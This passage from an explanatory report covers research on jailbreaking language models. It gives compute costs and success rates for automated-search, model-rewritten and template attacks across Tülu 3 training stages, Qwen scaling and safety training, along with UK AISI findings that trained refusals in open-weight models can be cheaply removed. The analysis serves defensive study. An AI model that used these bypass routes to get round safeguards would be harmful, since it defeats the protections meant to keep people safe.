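They add up these operations over the attack and record the average total at which half of the requests have produced a harmful answer. A higher figure means the model takes more operations to break.

The researchers applied this to four training stages of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, an open model. The table shows the amount of computation in trillions of operations, with the success rate after ten steps in brackets.

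| Training stage | Automated search | Prompts rewritten by another model | Known templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59 (100%) | 11 (100%) | 9 (100%) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Never reached half (31%) | Never reached half (42%) | 52 (50%) |
| Then direct preference optimisation | 521 (52%) | 80 (75%) | 41 (67%) |
| Then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 504 (54%) | 72 (79%) | 26 (90%) |

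Supervised fine-tuning made the model much harder to attack. Preference training then made it easier to attack, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks made it easier still, though it remained harder to attack than the base model. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data covered too few attacks and that rewards for correct answers may have weakened refusals, but they didn't test these explanations. The result is for one model family, but it shows that later alignment training doesn't necessarily add to the protection from earlier stages.

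Even training aimed at safety had mixed effects. Safety-focused reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B lowered the success rate of rewritten prompts from 98% to 75%. The rate for known templates hardly changed, falling from 86% to 83%, but the rate for automated search rose from 36% to 67%. The training used adversarial prompts in natural language, which may explain why it didn't help against the odd strings that automated search produces.

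Increasing model size also protected against some attacks more than others. Between the 0.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the effort required for an attack rose twentyfold for automated search but only 2.8 times for known templates. An attacker who can choose between methods can use the easiest one, so a developer has to make that one harder.

All these attacks were cheap. The automated search took about 3 to 10 GPU-hours for 200 requests, or one to three minutes per request. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, each request cost between 3 and 10 cents. For attacks on a commercial system with filters and bans, expert time and lost accounts are likely to matter more than computing costs, and counting operations leaves them out. The study also covered only small open models and didn't include attacks that adapt to a particular defence.

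### Models that anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model's weights, meaning its learned parameters, anyone who downloads them can switch off any filter supplied with the model, and the developer can't ban those users or repair their copies. Only the protections inside the model remain, and UK AISI points out that basic techniques can cheaply remove its trained refusals. The institute's testers broke open-weight models much faster than well-defended closed ones.

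Open models can also help people attack closed ones. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed attacks on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and tried them on Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a closed model. The attacks succeeded 15% of the time, and more computing didn't raise the rate much. A weak open model can therefore help people find some attacks on a stronger system with little computing, though the attacks weren't reliable in this test.

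Developers can try to protect a model by removing dangerous material from its original training data, so that the model never learns it. In October 2026, UK AISI reported that this was effective and selective for open protein models, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. Someone who has the removed data may be able to teach it to the model.

The safeguards on closed models also lose some of their value as open models catch up. In July 2026, UK AISI found that two recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. A well-defended closed model can still delay broad access to a dangerous ability and give others time to prepare, but by these figures the delay for cyber abilities is now only about half a year.
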